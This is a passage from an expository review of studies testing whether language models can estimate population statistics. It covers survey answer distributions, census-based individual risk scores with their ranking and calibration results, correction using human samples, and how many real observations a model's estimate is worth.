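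Da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, measured the two kinds of error separately. They used World Values Survey questions about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust, with up to 687 groups defined by country, survey wave and five personal traits. They tested six open-weight models, some with extra cultural training, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the older Mixtral.

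The study's accuracy score compares each group's distribution in the survey with the model's. Its structure score ranks pairs of groups by how far apart they are, once in the survey and once in the model's answers, and correlates the two rankings. Both scores have a maximum of 1. Over 164 combinations of model version, question and answer format, the median accuracy was about 0.83 and the median structure about 0.06. Even when a model's answers varied between groups as much as people's do, or more, they usually didn't match the survey on which groups differed most.

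This counts against the generous reading of the worked example, in which the differences are right and only the level is off. However, da Silva and colleagues used token probabilities or sampled answers, and models often do better when they state percentages. Sampling noise in small groups also limits the structure score even a perfect model could reach. The score ignores the direction of the differences. If the true rates in three groups are 10%, 20% and 40%, a model that gives 40%, 30% and 10% gets a perfect structure score, because every pair is the right distance apart.

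Evidence from a system that returns probabilities directly is also mixed. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, compared probabilities from TypeSafe's Jev with archived Pew surveys of Americans. Each row of the table gives the share choosing the first of two answers, and the last column is calculated with Plečko and colleagues' formula.

| Question | Survey | Jev | Error in points | Score |
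|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a retirement account | 56.4% | 69.7% | 13.3 | 0 |
| Has medical debt | 30.0% | 32.0% | 2.0 | 90 |
| Public education in 2050 | 44.7% | 28.7% | 16.0 | 0 |
| Political division in 2050 | 70.0% | 76.7% | 6.7 | 67 |
| Men and women similar at parenting | 33.5% | 57.0% | 23.5 | 0 |
| Men and women similar at work | 63.3% | 61.3% | 1.9 | 86 |

The average score is about 40, even though half the answers are within 7 points of the survey. In the last row, Jev also had the overall share nearly right but greatly exaggerated how much people with traditional values differ from it. Among men who described themselves as having traditional values, 56% said that men and women have similar workplace abilities, while Jev's figure was 16%. Among women with traditional values, the survey figure was 62% and Jev's was 20%.

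### Rates near zero and near one half

The zero point of Plečko and colleagues' score depends on the overall rate, so the same error can lower the score by very different amounts. Suppose the true rates are 45% and 55%, and a model answers 52.5% and 62.5%. As in the earlier example, the difference between its answers is exactly right and both answers are 7.5 points too high. But answering 50% for everyone is off by only 5 points here, so the model scores 0 instead of 50.

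This may explain some of the worst results. GPT-4.1 scored 0 on 11 of its tasks. Eight of these concern marijuana, which roughly half of American adults have tried. Two concern health insurance and one concerns cigarettes.

Plečko and colleagues repeated these 11 tasks with web search available to GPT-4.1, and it again scored 0 on all of them. The answers were still poor, but they may have improved, because the formula turns every negative score into 0. On a task like the one above, search could have reduced the error from 20 points to 6 without changing the score. Searching was also difficult because a web page is unlikely to contain a ready-made table of marijuana use by age, education and sex. An agent with the survey files can calculate such figures. In an example from *LongDA* (2026), an agent grouped NHANES respondents by age and education, applied the survey weights and calculated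 an overall obesity rate of 40.3%.

For rare outcomes, the coarse ranges can also push a score to 0. If a disease affects 1% of every group, choosing the right range gives an error of 1.5 percentage points, while answering 0% gives an error of only 1, so even a model that always chooses the right range can't score above 0. The same is true of any uniform rate up to 1.25%. But most of the eight outcomes in the harder tasks are much more common than that. For an outcome with an overall rate of 12%, with group rates spread evenly within the ranges, rounding adds an average error of 1.25 percentage points, which lowers the score by about 10 points. Coarse ranges therefore account for only a small part of the gap between 33 and 100.

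### Extra training and memorised tables

Plečko and colleagues also tested whether models could learn the rates from examples. For each of two surveys, they had Gemma 3 27B write 2,500 short stories about individual respondents, such as a 22-year-old bookshop worker who had never tried marijuana. They then trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on the stories.

Training on the drug-use stories hardly improved the multiple-choice answers. With probability ranges, it raised Llama's score on six of the ten tasks with one condition and Mistral's on three of them. On the 33 drug-use tasks with several conditions, both models scored 0 before and after training. Training on the health stories had no consistent effect.

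That is weak evidence about what a model could learn from the billions of words in its ordinary training text. If 2,500 people fall into 100 groups, each group has 25 members on average, and an estimate of a true 20% rate would have a standard error of 8 points, so the stories could not establish such rates precisely. Scores that start at 0 can also hide progress, as they can with web search.

An alternative is to train a model on the statistics directly. Plečko and colleagues decided against this because they thought it would teach facts instead of probabilities. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model trained this way that is small enough to run on a single graphics card. On opinion surveys from the same families as its training data, the model identified the direction of group differences as well as Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did. However, direction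 is easier to get right than size, and the paper's author founded the company that sells the model.

Models did best on arrests, the census, degrees and occupations. For all of these except the census, the exact tables behind the questions are on the agencies' websites. Plečko and colleagues tested for memorisation by checking whether Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 scored higher on questions whose text the models could predict well, and found no sign of it. But a model can learn a table without ever seeing a question about it. For a user who wants to know what share of nurses are women, a figure learned from a government table is as useful as one inferred from stories about nurses, but it gives no reason to trust the model on figures that aren't in any table.

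Safety training might make models reluctant to distinguish people by sex or race. Most models did slightly better on the 51 tasks that mention neither than on the 118 that mention at least one, but the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways.

### From wrong rates to wrong causes

The argument then moves from frequencies to causes. Plečko and colleagues rely on the causal hierarchy theorem, which implies that frequencies alone can't determine the effect of an intervention, and add that causal assumptions alone can't either. Suppose someone wants to know how exercise affects blood pressure, and age is the only thing that influences both. Then

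P(high pressure | do(exercise)) = Σ P(age) × P(high pressure | exercise, age),

where "do" means that people are made to exercise and the sum runs over all ages. The assumption about age justifies the formula, but the formula also needs the rates. If a model's rates differ from the true ones, Plečko and colleagues argue, nothing guarantees its causal answers, even if its causal assumptions are correct.

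This holds for a model that works out effects this way. But a model may instead repeat clinical trial results from its training data, which it can do without having learned the rates in the general population. Errors can also cancel. If the two groups in the worked example were the control and treatment groups of a randomised trial, the effect would be the 10-point difference, which the model gets exactly right despite scoring 50.

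The condition is also too strict, since it would rule out surveys as well as language models. No survey gives the exact distribution, but epidemiologists still estimate causal effects from surveys and attach margins of error. The size of a model's errors matters, as does whether they differ between the groups being compared. In the Jev results, the error was 2 points overall but more than 40 points in a subgroup, and an effect calculated from rates like those could be badly wrong.

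### Opinions and choices in SimBench

In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on what people think and choose. They combined 20 datasets, whose participants came from more than 130 countries, and tested how well 45 models predicted a population's answers to each question. As predictions, they used the percentages that instruction-tuned models stated and the probabilities that base models assigned to the answer tokens.

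The score again measures improvement over an even split. For question i, with human distribution Pᵢ and predicted distribution Qᵢ,

Sᵢ = 100 × (1 − TVD(Pᵢ, Qᵢ) / average TVD of an even split),

where TVD is the total variation distance and the average covers the whole dataset. Unlike Plečko and colleagues' score, it can be negative.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored highest with 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 with 34.6, DeepSeek-R1 with 34.5 and o4-mini with 29.0. Ten models scored below 0. Claude's score is close to the 41 in the earlier table only by coincidence, since the questions and the zero points differ.

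The scores behind averages like these vary widely. Claude scored 67 on American opinion questions, 6 on choices between gambles and −38 on a set of moral dilemmas. Hu and colleagues see a gap between how well models predict what people say they value and how well they predict what people choose. But Claude scored 71 on another set of dilemmas from the same Moral Machine project, so the difference between opinions and choices can't fully explain the variation.

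The test also included questions about groups within a population, on topics where groups differ a lot. The five best models scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower when a question named a group than when the same question covered the whole population. The loss was largest for groups defined by how religious they are, at 9.9 points, and smallest for men and women, at 1.2. A model that gave the same answer regardless of the group would also lose most where groups differ most, so the small losses don't show that the models adjusted their answers correctly.

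Hu and colleagues also found that instruction tuning helps on questions where people agree and hurts where opinion is divided. Part of this may come from how they measured the answers, since they used token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for instruction-tuned models. Near-even answers, like those base models gave to the earlier census questionnaire, also score well wherever people happen to be evenly divided.

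More reasoning did not help much. Claude's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 with a reasoning budget of 4,000 tokens, and o4-mini gained about one point at its higher setting. Larger models did better, and across eight models the scores correlated at 0.94 (95% interval about 0.7 to 0.99) with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. If that relationship holds, current models should beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

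### Correcting predictions with human data

If a model's errors are regular, a little human data may be enough to remove them. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues tried this in *Beyond Sociodemographic Prompting* (2025) with 15 models and 92 questions from three surveys. They fitted a regression that predicts the true share of each answer from the share the model gave it, then rescaled the predictions to add up to one.

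Suppose that, in the regression, the true share averages 0.1 plus 0.6 times the predicted share. A model's prediction of 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% then becomes 52%, 22%, 13% and 13%. The correction keeps the order of the answers but makes the distribution less extreme.

They measured alignment with human answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and the correction raised it by an average of 16.3%. These are the averages for five of the models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B, when the prompt named no group:

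| How the model answered | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Described percentages | 80.1 | 85.1 |
| Five samples of one answer | 64.0 | 84.6 |
| One answer to each of five paraphrases | 64.1 | 84.6 |

Most of the improvement comes from correcting distributions that are bound to be crude because each is built from only five single answers. Five human examples were often enough to bring the error close to its lowest level. Corrections learned on two surveys also improved most results on the third.

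Some of the gains don't reflect the model's knowledge, because the correction seems to have improved the alignment by discarding the model's answers. On the World Values Survey, nine of the 15 combinations of model and method in that comparison ended with an alignment of exactly 80.3. With described percentages, Claude, Llama and Mistral Large had identical corrected scores for people on high, middle and low incomes. Three different models would be unlikely to match so closely if the regression were still using their predictions. A regression line with a slope of zero would produce this result, because it gives every answer the same share whatever the model predicted.

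A second approach keeps the model's predictions and estimates their average error from a human sample. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this correction term a rectifier. In its simplest form,

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (answer − prediction) in the human sample.

Suppose a model's predictions average 28% over 10,000 profiles. For 400 people who also answered the question, the predictions average 27%, but 16% said yes. Correcting for that difference gives an estimate of 28% + (16% − 27%) = 17%.

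In the worked example, a human sample would show that the model's answers are 7.5 points too high, and subtracting 7.5 points gives the correct rates of 10% and 20%. No single shift could improve the constant answer of 15%, so the model's answers, which scored 50, are a better starting point for correction than the constant answer, which scored 67. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) shows more generally that the precision of a corrected estimate depends on how hard the model's errors are to correct, not on how accurate the model is.

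The reduction in sample size can be small, however. In the two-group example, the variance of one person's answer is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. Subtracting the correct group rate from each answer reduces the variance to 0.125, because most of the variation is between people in the same group. Even perfect group rates would therefore cut the number of respondents needed for the overall figure by about 2%.

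The method can help more with small groups. If 400 respondents fall into 20 equal groups with rates like these, estimating each group's rate separately gives standard errors of about 8 points. One correction estimated from all 400 has a standard error below 2 points, but it works only if the model is wrong by about the same amount in every group. Kambhatla and colleagues' regression, which also applied one rule to everyone, raised Llama 3.2's alignment with people in Central Africa from 71.2 to 81.2 but lowered its alignment with Australians and New Zealanders from 94.7 to 83.5.

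## Risk scores for individuals from census records

Surveys also record each respondent's answers, so researchers can test a model's probabilities on individuals. They describe a respondent to the model, leave out one fact and ask how likely it is. They can't mark a single answer right or wrong, because a 30% chance is compatible with either outcome, but they can judge how good the probabilities are by comparing them with the outcomes for thousands of respondents. Unlike the group-level scores above, this method doesn't require an estimate of the true rate for every combination of traits.

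*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) introduced folktexts, a software package for such tests. The 17 models tested in the paper are now old, but later researchers have used the package on other models and data.

### From a record to a score

Folktexts uses the 2018 American Community Survey. It turns a respondent's coded answers into a short description, which gives the survey's country and year, then lists traits in sentences such as "Age is: 50 years old." In the main task, the model judges whether a working person had an income above $50,000, as 37% did. The model gets ten traits, including age, sex, race, education, occupation and weekly hours. The other four tasks are to judge whether someone has a job, has public health insurance, moved home in the past year, or commutes for more than 20 minutes.

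Cruz and colleagues obtained each score in two ways. First, they offered the answers as options A and B, rescaled the probabilities of the answer tokens, and averaged over both orders of the options. Second, they asked the model for a probability between 0 and 1, began its answer with "0." and took the most likely digits. They tested eight open-weight base models, the instruction-tuned version of each, and GPT-4o mini, which has no public base version.

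The comparison included two conventional models, logistic regression and XGBoost, trained on 1.5 million other census records. Logistic regression adds up a weighted contribution from each trait, and XGBoost combines many decision trees. All the models scored the same 160,000 people.

### Ranking and calibration

*AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

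The *expected calibration error* compares scores with frequencies. Cruz and colleagues sorted people into ten bins by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and calculated

ECE = Σ (share of people in the bin) × |average score in the bin − share with the outcome|.

Suppose two of five workers earn more than $50,000. A model scores those two at 96% and 92%, and the other three at 78%, 75% and 72%. Both high earners score above the others, so the AUC is 1. But the average score is 83%, while only 40% of the group are high earners. If the top two scores go in one bin and the other three in a second, the first bin is off by 6 points and the second by 75, so the calibration error is 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.47. A cut-off of 50% misclassifies three of the five workers, even though a cut-off of 85% would classify everyone correctly.

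Conversely, a score of 40% for everyone has a calibration error of 0 but an AUC of only 0.5.

### Results for income

These are the results for GPT-4o mini, six of the eight pairs of open models, and the two conventional models:

| Model | AUC, answer tokens | Calibration error, answer tokens | AUC, stated number | Calibration error, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, tuned | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
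| Mixtral 8x22B, base | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, tuned | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, base | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, tuned | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
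| Mistral 7B, base | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B, base | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

| Trained on census records | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| XGBoost | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Most of the language models ranked people better than logistic regression did when their scores came from answer tokens, even though they were given no examples. The comparison may favor the language models, because they were given the name of the occupation, while the conventional models were given a numerical code with more than 500 values, which a linear model may not use well. XGBoost ranked people better than any of the language models did. No language model had an AUC above 0.58 for predicting whether people had recently moved home, compared with 0.61 for logistic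 regression and 0.74 for XGBoost.

The instruction-tuned Gemma 7B had the problem shown in the five-worker example. It gave nearly everyone a high probability of earning more than $50,000, yet its scores ranked people well. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B had a milder form of the same problem. Its AUC was 0.85, but only 62% of its yes-or-no predictions were right, while answering "no" for everyone would have been right 63% of the time.

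### How instruction tuning changes the scores

The base models' answer-token scores were mostly close to 50%, while the tuned models' scores were often close to 0% or 100%. Averaging over option orders can pull scores towards 50%, which may partly explain the base models' scores. For Llama 3 70B, tuning did not change the ranking. But the base model's confidence in the answer it rated more likely averaged 7 percentage points below its accuracy, while the tuned model's averaged 22 points above.

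Tuned models gave extreme scores even when the description contained little information. Cruz and colleagues first gave Mixtral 8x7B only a person's race and place of birth, then added the other traits two at a time. Depending on how many traits were included, the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.06 for the base model and from 0.16 to 0.41 for the tuned one. Both models gave more confident scores as traits were added, so the tuned model did respond to the amount of evidence.

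The effect on calibration was less uniform. Across eight pairs of models and five tasks, tuning raised the calibration error of the answer-token scores in 29 of 40 comparisons. The error rose for all eight pairs on commuting times but for only four on health insurance.

Later studies have found similar changes on quiz questions. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), tuning six models raised their average accuracy by 3.7 points and their calibration error by 13.1 points. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that many tuned models put nearly all the probability on one option, though Mistral's models were a notable exception. On the census tasks, however, tuning raised Mistral 7B's calibration error on commuting times from 0.05 to 0.41.

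Base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tests, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). Each question on such a test has one correct answer, but two people with the same ten census traits may have different incomes, so even a perfect model would have to give many people scores between 20% and 80%.

### Extreme scores and missing knowledge

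Suppose we applied Wagner and Abend's best policy for a forced choice to XGBoost's estimates of who is a high earner, changing every score above 50% to 100% and the rest to 0%. When all scores are 0% or 100%, the calibration error equals the share of wrong answers. XGBoost classifies 82% of people correctly, so its calibration error would rise from 0.00 to 0.18, with no change in what it had learned.

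The tuned models come close to this pattern. GPT-4o mini was wrong about 26% of people and had a calibration error of 0.24. The figures were 24% and 0.21 for Mixtral 8x22B, and 31% and 0.27 for Llama 3 70B. A calibration error of about 0.2 from answer tokens is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the rates.

Asking for a number is a better test than reading the probabilities of the answer tokens. It reduced the calibration error in 38 of 45 comparisons of tuned models, though results for base models were mixed. For GPT-4o mini on income, the error fell from 0.24 to 0.05. On the same task, the model's stated numbers had a Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better), between XGBoost's 0.13 and logistic regression's 0.18. Its answer-token probabilities scored 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.23 from giving everyone the true average of 37%.

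Stated numbers usually ranked people slightly worse. Cruz and colleagues suggest this is because the models used only a few different numbers, which left many people tied.

### Learning an order without learning a rate

Some stated numbers also ranked people well but were poorly calibrated. The tuned Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini ranked incomes about equally well, but Llama's calibration error was 0.25 and GPT-4o mini's was 0.05. On employment the order reversed, with 0.05 for Llama and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini. So neither model was better on both tasks at turning what it had learned into probabilities.

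A model could learn to rank people by income from text that contains no statistics. Many kinds of writing imply that surgeons earn more than cashiers, but few give the share of workers who earn more than $50,000. That share also changes with inflation, while the order of occupations by pay changes slowly. A high AUC doesn't even show that a model has learned how much a trait matters, since scores of 51% and 52% put two people in the same order as scores of 5% and 90%.

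Cruz and colleagues point out that on every task at least one model stated well-calibrated probabilities. But the best-calibrated models for moving home and commuting times had AUCs of 0.50 and 0.52. Their probabilities roughly matched the overall rate of the outcome but gave almost no information about who was more likely to have it.

Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, measured a language model's knowledge by the number of survey records a conventional model would need to predict equally well. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of Americans from the 2021 Panel Study of Income Dynamics and asked it to answer as each person. To match GPT-4, a conventional model would need at least 590 records for home ownership, at least 41 for drinking, and at least 17 for hourly wages. For smoking, they couldn't show that it would need more than one.

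GPT-4 was wrong about equally often on home ownership (24%) and smoking (23%). Similar error rates can reflect very different amounts of knowledge, because predictions about something rare can be mostly right without any information about individuals. The error rate also depends on how often a model answers "yes", so a model that ranked people accurately by how likely they were to smoke could still score badly if it answered "yes" too often.

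Correcting the overall level of the scores takes much less human data than correcting their ranking. A random sample of 100 workers would be enough to estimate the 37% rate to within about 10 points, but learning how ten traits combine takes far more data.

### Later models and other countries

In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) used folktexts on 31 datasets, including census records, flight delays and hospital readmissions. They also hid other columns, which brought the total to 316 tasks. They tested four instruction-tuned models using their answer tokens. On the 31 main tasks, average AUC ranged from 0.66 for Mistral 7B to 0.77 for GPT-4o. The median calibration error was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B.

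The scores were often too high or too low across their whole range, unlike in polarisation, where high scores are too high and low scores are too low. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models often identified the relevant traits but misestimated how common the outcome was. The researchers read the scores from answer tokens, so some of these errors may come from a bias toward "yes" or "no" rather than a wrong estimate of the rate.

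Success on one question poorly predicted success on another question about the same data. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's AUC was between datasets, and the rest was between questions within a dataset. The spread of the scores was a better predictor. On tasks where the scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, GPT-4o mini's average AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.72 overall. When a model gives everyone nearly the same score, the scores often do little to separate people who have the outcome from those who don't.

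Stated probabilities have also done better on German data. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had ten open-weight models predict how individual Americans and Germans voted or answered opinion questions. When they averaged the predictions within groups such as women or residents of one state, the distributions the models stated were consistently closest to the real answers. This held for the 2025 German election, which took place after most of the models' training data ended.

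A trained model's advantage in calibration depends on having data from the right population. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, trained XGBoost on first-year students at a Chinese university to predict who would exceed a threshold on a depression questionnaire, then tested it on second-years. The share above the threshold was 16.3% among the first-years and 24.4% among the second-years. With a cut-off of 50%, versions of GPT and Gemini given two and four examples classified the second-years better than XGBoost did, but XGBoost's probabilities still had the lowest Brier score.

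Good ranking with a poor sense of the overall level is common but not universal:

- In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026), models had a general idea of how long cancer patients survive but ranked individual patients less well than a trained model did. Their calibration was usually poor too.
- GPT-4.1 did badly at both when it predicted whether students would get the next step of an exercise right, in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026). Its estimates were too high, and their correlation with the outcomes was at most 0.10.
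- On two sets of hospital records in *TRIAGE* (2026), GPT-5.1 trailed a trained network by 7 and 47 points on a ranking measure suited to rare outcomes.
- In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, none of four models predicted individual Americans' survey answers better than a simple lookup by demographic group.

Models can do much better when the prompt supplies comparable rates. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated how often an AI agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, given the success rates of other agents. Their calibration errors were between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. The models were estimating rates for whole agents, not outcomes for individuals, but the results suggest that a prompt can supply the overall level when a model lacks it.

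### Calibration within groups

In Cruz and colleagues' income task, the tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black respondents scores 17 points lower on average than Asian respondents who were equally likely to have a high income. The gap was 13 points for Yi 34B and smaller for the other models. Yet shuffling race between respondents hardly changed how well the models ranked people. Cruz and colleagues suggest that extreme scores partly explain the gap by exaggerating the effects of other traits that differ between the groups.

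*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) describes a related problem in guessing voters' race from their names. In Florida, GPT-4o's token probabilities had a calibration error of 0.16. A small classifier trained on labels from a language model reduced the error to 0.03. But the intervals for racial gaps estimated from the classifier's probabilities contained the true gap in only five of 12 comparisons of turnout and income, and in none of six comparisons of party registration.

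The conditioning set may explain much of this. Suppose 60% of voters with a certain name are Black. If Black voters are more likely than others to be Democrats, the Black share is above 60% among Democrats with that name and below 60% among Republicans. A score based on the name alone assigns 60% to both groups, so it makes the racial gap in party registration look smaller than it is.

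## Statistics that were never published

A model that gives the correct share of women among nurses may only be recalling a figure from a government table. To test whether it can infer rates for the many groups that no table covers, researchers have to rule out recall.

It is hard to check whether a model has memorised a table. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports tests that asked models to reproduce rows of famous datasets. The models reproduced almost nothing from Adult, a table of census incomes, or from a Titanic passenger list, although both are widely available online. On Iris, a table of flower measurements, one Qwen model completed 182 of 250 rows and a Llama model completed 5. According to *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026), public tables like these are almost certainly in the training data. A model that can't reproduce a table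 may therefore still have learned from it, and Plečko and colleagues' check for memorised questions can't rule this out either. Asking for figures that nobody has written down is safer.

### Averages under random conditions

For *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) calculated new averages from the NHANES health survey, job listings on the employment site Glassdoor, and PitchBook, a database of private companies and their funding. One question asks for the average weight of American adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. Anyone can calculate the answer from the survey files, but probably nobody had published it.

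| Subject | No condition | One | Two | Three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 14 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 74 |
| Company funding | 4 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 61 |
| Salaries | 1 | 16 | 20 | 6 | 43 |

A program generated the questions with conditions as follows:

1. Draw one, two or three traits at random, with values that occur in the data.
2. Select the records that match all of them, and start again if there are too few.
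3. Calculate the subgroup's average and its standard error.
4. Keep the question if this average differs from the overall average by at least 5% and by more than one standard error.

The 19 questions without conditions ask for overall averages, which may well have been published. Some of the harder questions may also be easier than they look. Renda and colleagues write that each added condition must change the average by at least 5%, but their algorithm compares the subgroup only with the whole dataset. If diabetes alone raises average weight by 10%, a question about people who have diabetes and were born in spring would pass even if birth season made no difference.

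### A distribution for the unknown average

The model is prompted for a probability distribution instead of a single figure, and this distribution serves as its prior. The model gives the parameters of a normal distribution (a bell curve) for quantities such as weight, and of a beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1, for proportions.

The spread must measure uncertainty about the average, not variation between people. Adults' weights might have a standard deviation of 20 kg, while a well-informed model's uncertainty about the average could be only 2 kg. Some versions of the prompt also warn about units. Llama 3.1 8B made such large unit errors that Renda and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. The five remaining models, which include GPT-4, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B, date from April 2025 or earlier.

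Renda and colleagues score an answer by taking the peak of the distribution as the model's estimate and measuring its distance from the true average. They compare this error with the error expected from averaging five records drawn at random from the same subgroup. The model's estimate counts as better if its error is smaller. They repeat the comparison with 10, 20 and 30 records.

They also combine the two sources, by updating the model's distribution with the same records, and compare the result with the records alone. These are the win rates for o4-mini:

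| Records | Health, model alone | Health, combined | Funding, model alone | Funding, combined | Salaries, model alone | Salaries, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69.9% | 76.7% | 60.0% | 71.7% | 39.1% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 54.8% | 65.8% | 50.0% | 70.0% | 26.1% | 69.6% |
| 20 | 45.2% | 57.5% | 48.3% | 66.7% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| 30 | 35.6% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 56.7% | 8.7% | 45.7% |

Each subject has so few questions that the margins of error reach about 15 points, but the results for salaries are still clearly the worst. This is evidence against o4-mini having recalled memorised rows, because the salary table is free to download while PitchBook requires a subscription.

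The gain from combining is largest where the model alone did worst. On salaries it usually lost to five job listings, yet adding its distribution improved on the listings 71.7% of the time. For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and n records with average x̄ and standard deviation σ, the combined estimate is

(m/s² + n·x̄/σ²) / (1/s² + n/σ²).

Suppose the true average salary is $100,000. The model's estimate is $90,000 with a standard deviation of $10,000, and five listings average $110,000, with a standard deviation of $30,000 among individual listings. Each source is off by $10,000, but the combined estimate is about $97,100. If the model's stated standard deviation were only $2,000, the listings would barely change its estimate, and the combined figure would be about $90,400.

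### Is an answer worth five observations?

According to the conference abstract of *OpenEstimate*, a model's prior is worth about five samples from the underlying data. By win rate, o4-mini's prior breaks even with around 15 records for health, 10 for funding and fewer than five for salaries. By average error, most of the models were no better than five records and some were much worse. However, that measure adds up errors in different units before comparing them, so variables with large numbers dominate it.

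The exchange rate also depends on how much people differ from one another. The average of n records is off by about 0.8σ/√n, so an answer with error e is as good as

n ≈ 0.64 × (σ/e)²

records. Suppose adults weigh 80 kg on average, with a standard deviation of 20 kg, and are 168 cm tall, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. An answer that is 5% off is worth 16 people for weight and less than one person for height. A few strangers tell us little about average weight, so even a mediocre guess can compete with them.

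We can use the same formula to turn the break-even points back into errors. The results suggest that o4-mini's median error was about 0.2 standard deviations for health, about 0.25 for funding and more than 0.36 for salaries. The funding figure is rough because the formula assumes a bell curve, while a few companies raise enormous sums.

A model might even reach five observations without knowing anything about the subgroups. If it ignores every condition and answers 80 kg, it is 4 kg off for a subgroup that only just passes the 5% rule, and its answer is as good as 16 observations. For a subgroup that is 10% heavier, the same answer is as good as four. This answer would have scored lower under a stricter rule and higher with no rule. Here too, the model's own overall average would be a better baseline.

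Sampling noise makes the model look less accurate than it is. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that they calculated the averages they treated as true from finite samples, and they drew the competing records from those same samples. If the survey includes 50 people from a subgroup, a model that gave the exact average for all such Americans would still differ from the survey's figure, and its answer would be scored as only about as accurate as an average of 50 records.

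The selection rule makes this worse because it favours subgroups whose averages are unusual by chance. With 50 people and the weights above, about one in six conditions that make no difference in the population would pass the rule. Some of the questions therefore involve differences that could not be predicted from knowledge of the population.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use a different method to estimate how many people a model is equivalent to. They have a model simulate people's answers and calculate a margin of error around the simulated average. The margin narrows as they simulate more answers and eventually excludes the human average, so they look for the largest number of answers at which it still contains that average on about 95% of questions. After an adjustment for the width of their margins, GPT-4o was equivalent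 to about 58 people on American opinion questions. None of the eight models was equivalent to much more than 20 people when simulating whether pupils would answer mathematics questions correctly.

This standard depends on a model's worst errors, while the win rate depends on its typical ones, so GPT-4o's 58 people and o4-mini's 15 health records cannot be compared directly.

### Claimed and actual worth

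A model's stated uncertainty also implies a number of observations. In the salary example, a standard deviation of $10,000 makes the model's answer equivalent to nine listings, and a standard deviation of $2,000 makes it equivalent to 225. For proportions, a beta distribution with parameters α and β counts as α + β observations, so Beta(2, 8) has a mean of 20% and is equivalent to observing ten people. If the model's confidence is justified, the implied number of observations roughly matches the actual number.

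*Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2025) studied both numbers in older models, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. For 25 invented tasks about proportions, the number of observations claimed in the answers depended more on the model than on the subject. It was higher for GPT models than for Llama models, and for Mistral 7B it was sometimes over a thousand.

To measure how useful the answers were, Selby and colleagues asked language models for the distribution of daily temperature and rainfall in December in 25 cities. They counted how many days of weather records a simple statistical model needed to predict other days better than the language models did. In many cases two days were enough, the fewest the comparison allowed. The language models did slightly better on large cities but had no strong advantage on cities in English-speaking countries.

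Climate averages are easy to find in print, so these were failures on questions that recall alone could have answered. But converting an error into an equivalent number of days of data is a harsh measure here too when temperatures vary little. By squared error, an answer that is one degree off is about as accurate as the average of 64 randomly chosen days where daily temperatures have a standard deviation of 8 degrees, but only as accurate as one day's temperature in a tropical city where the standard deviation is 1 degree.

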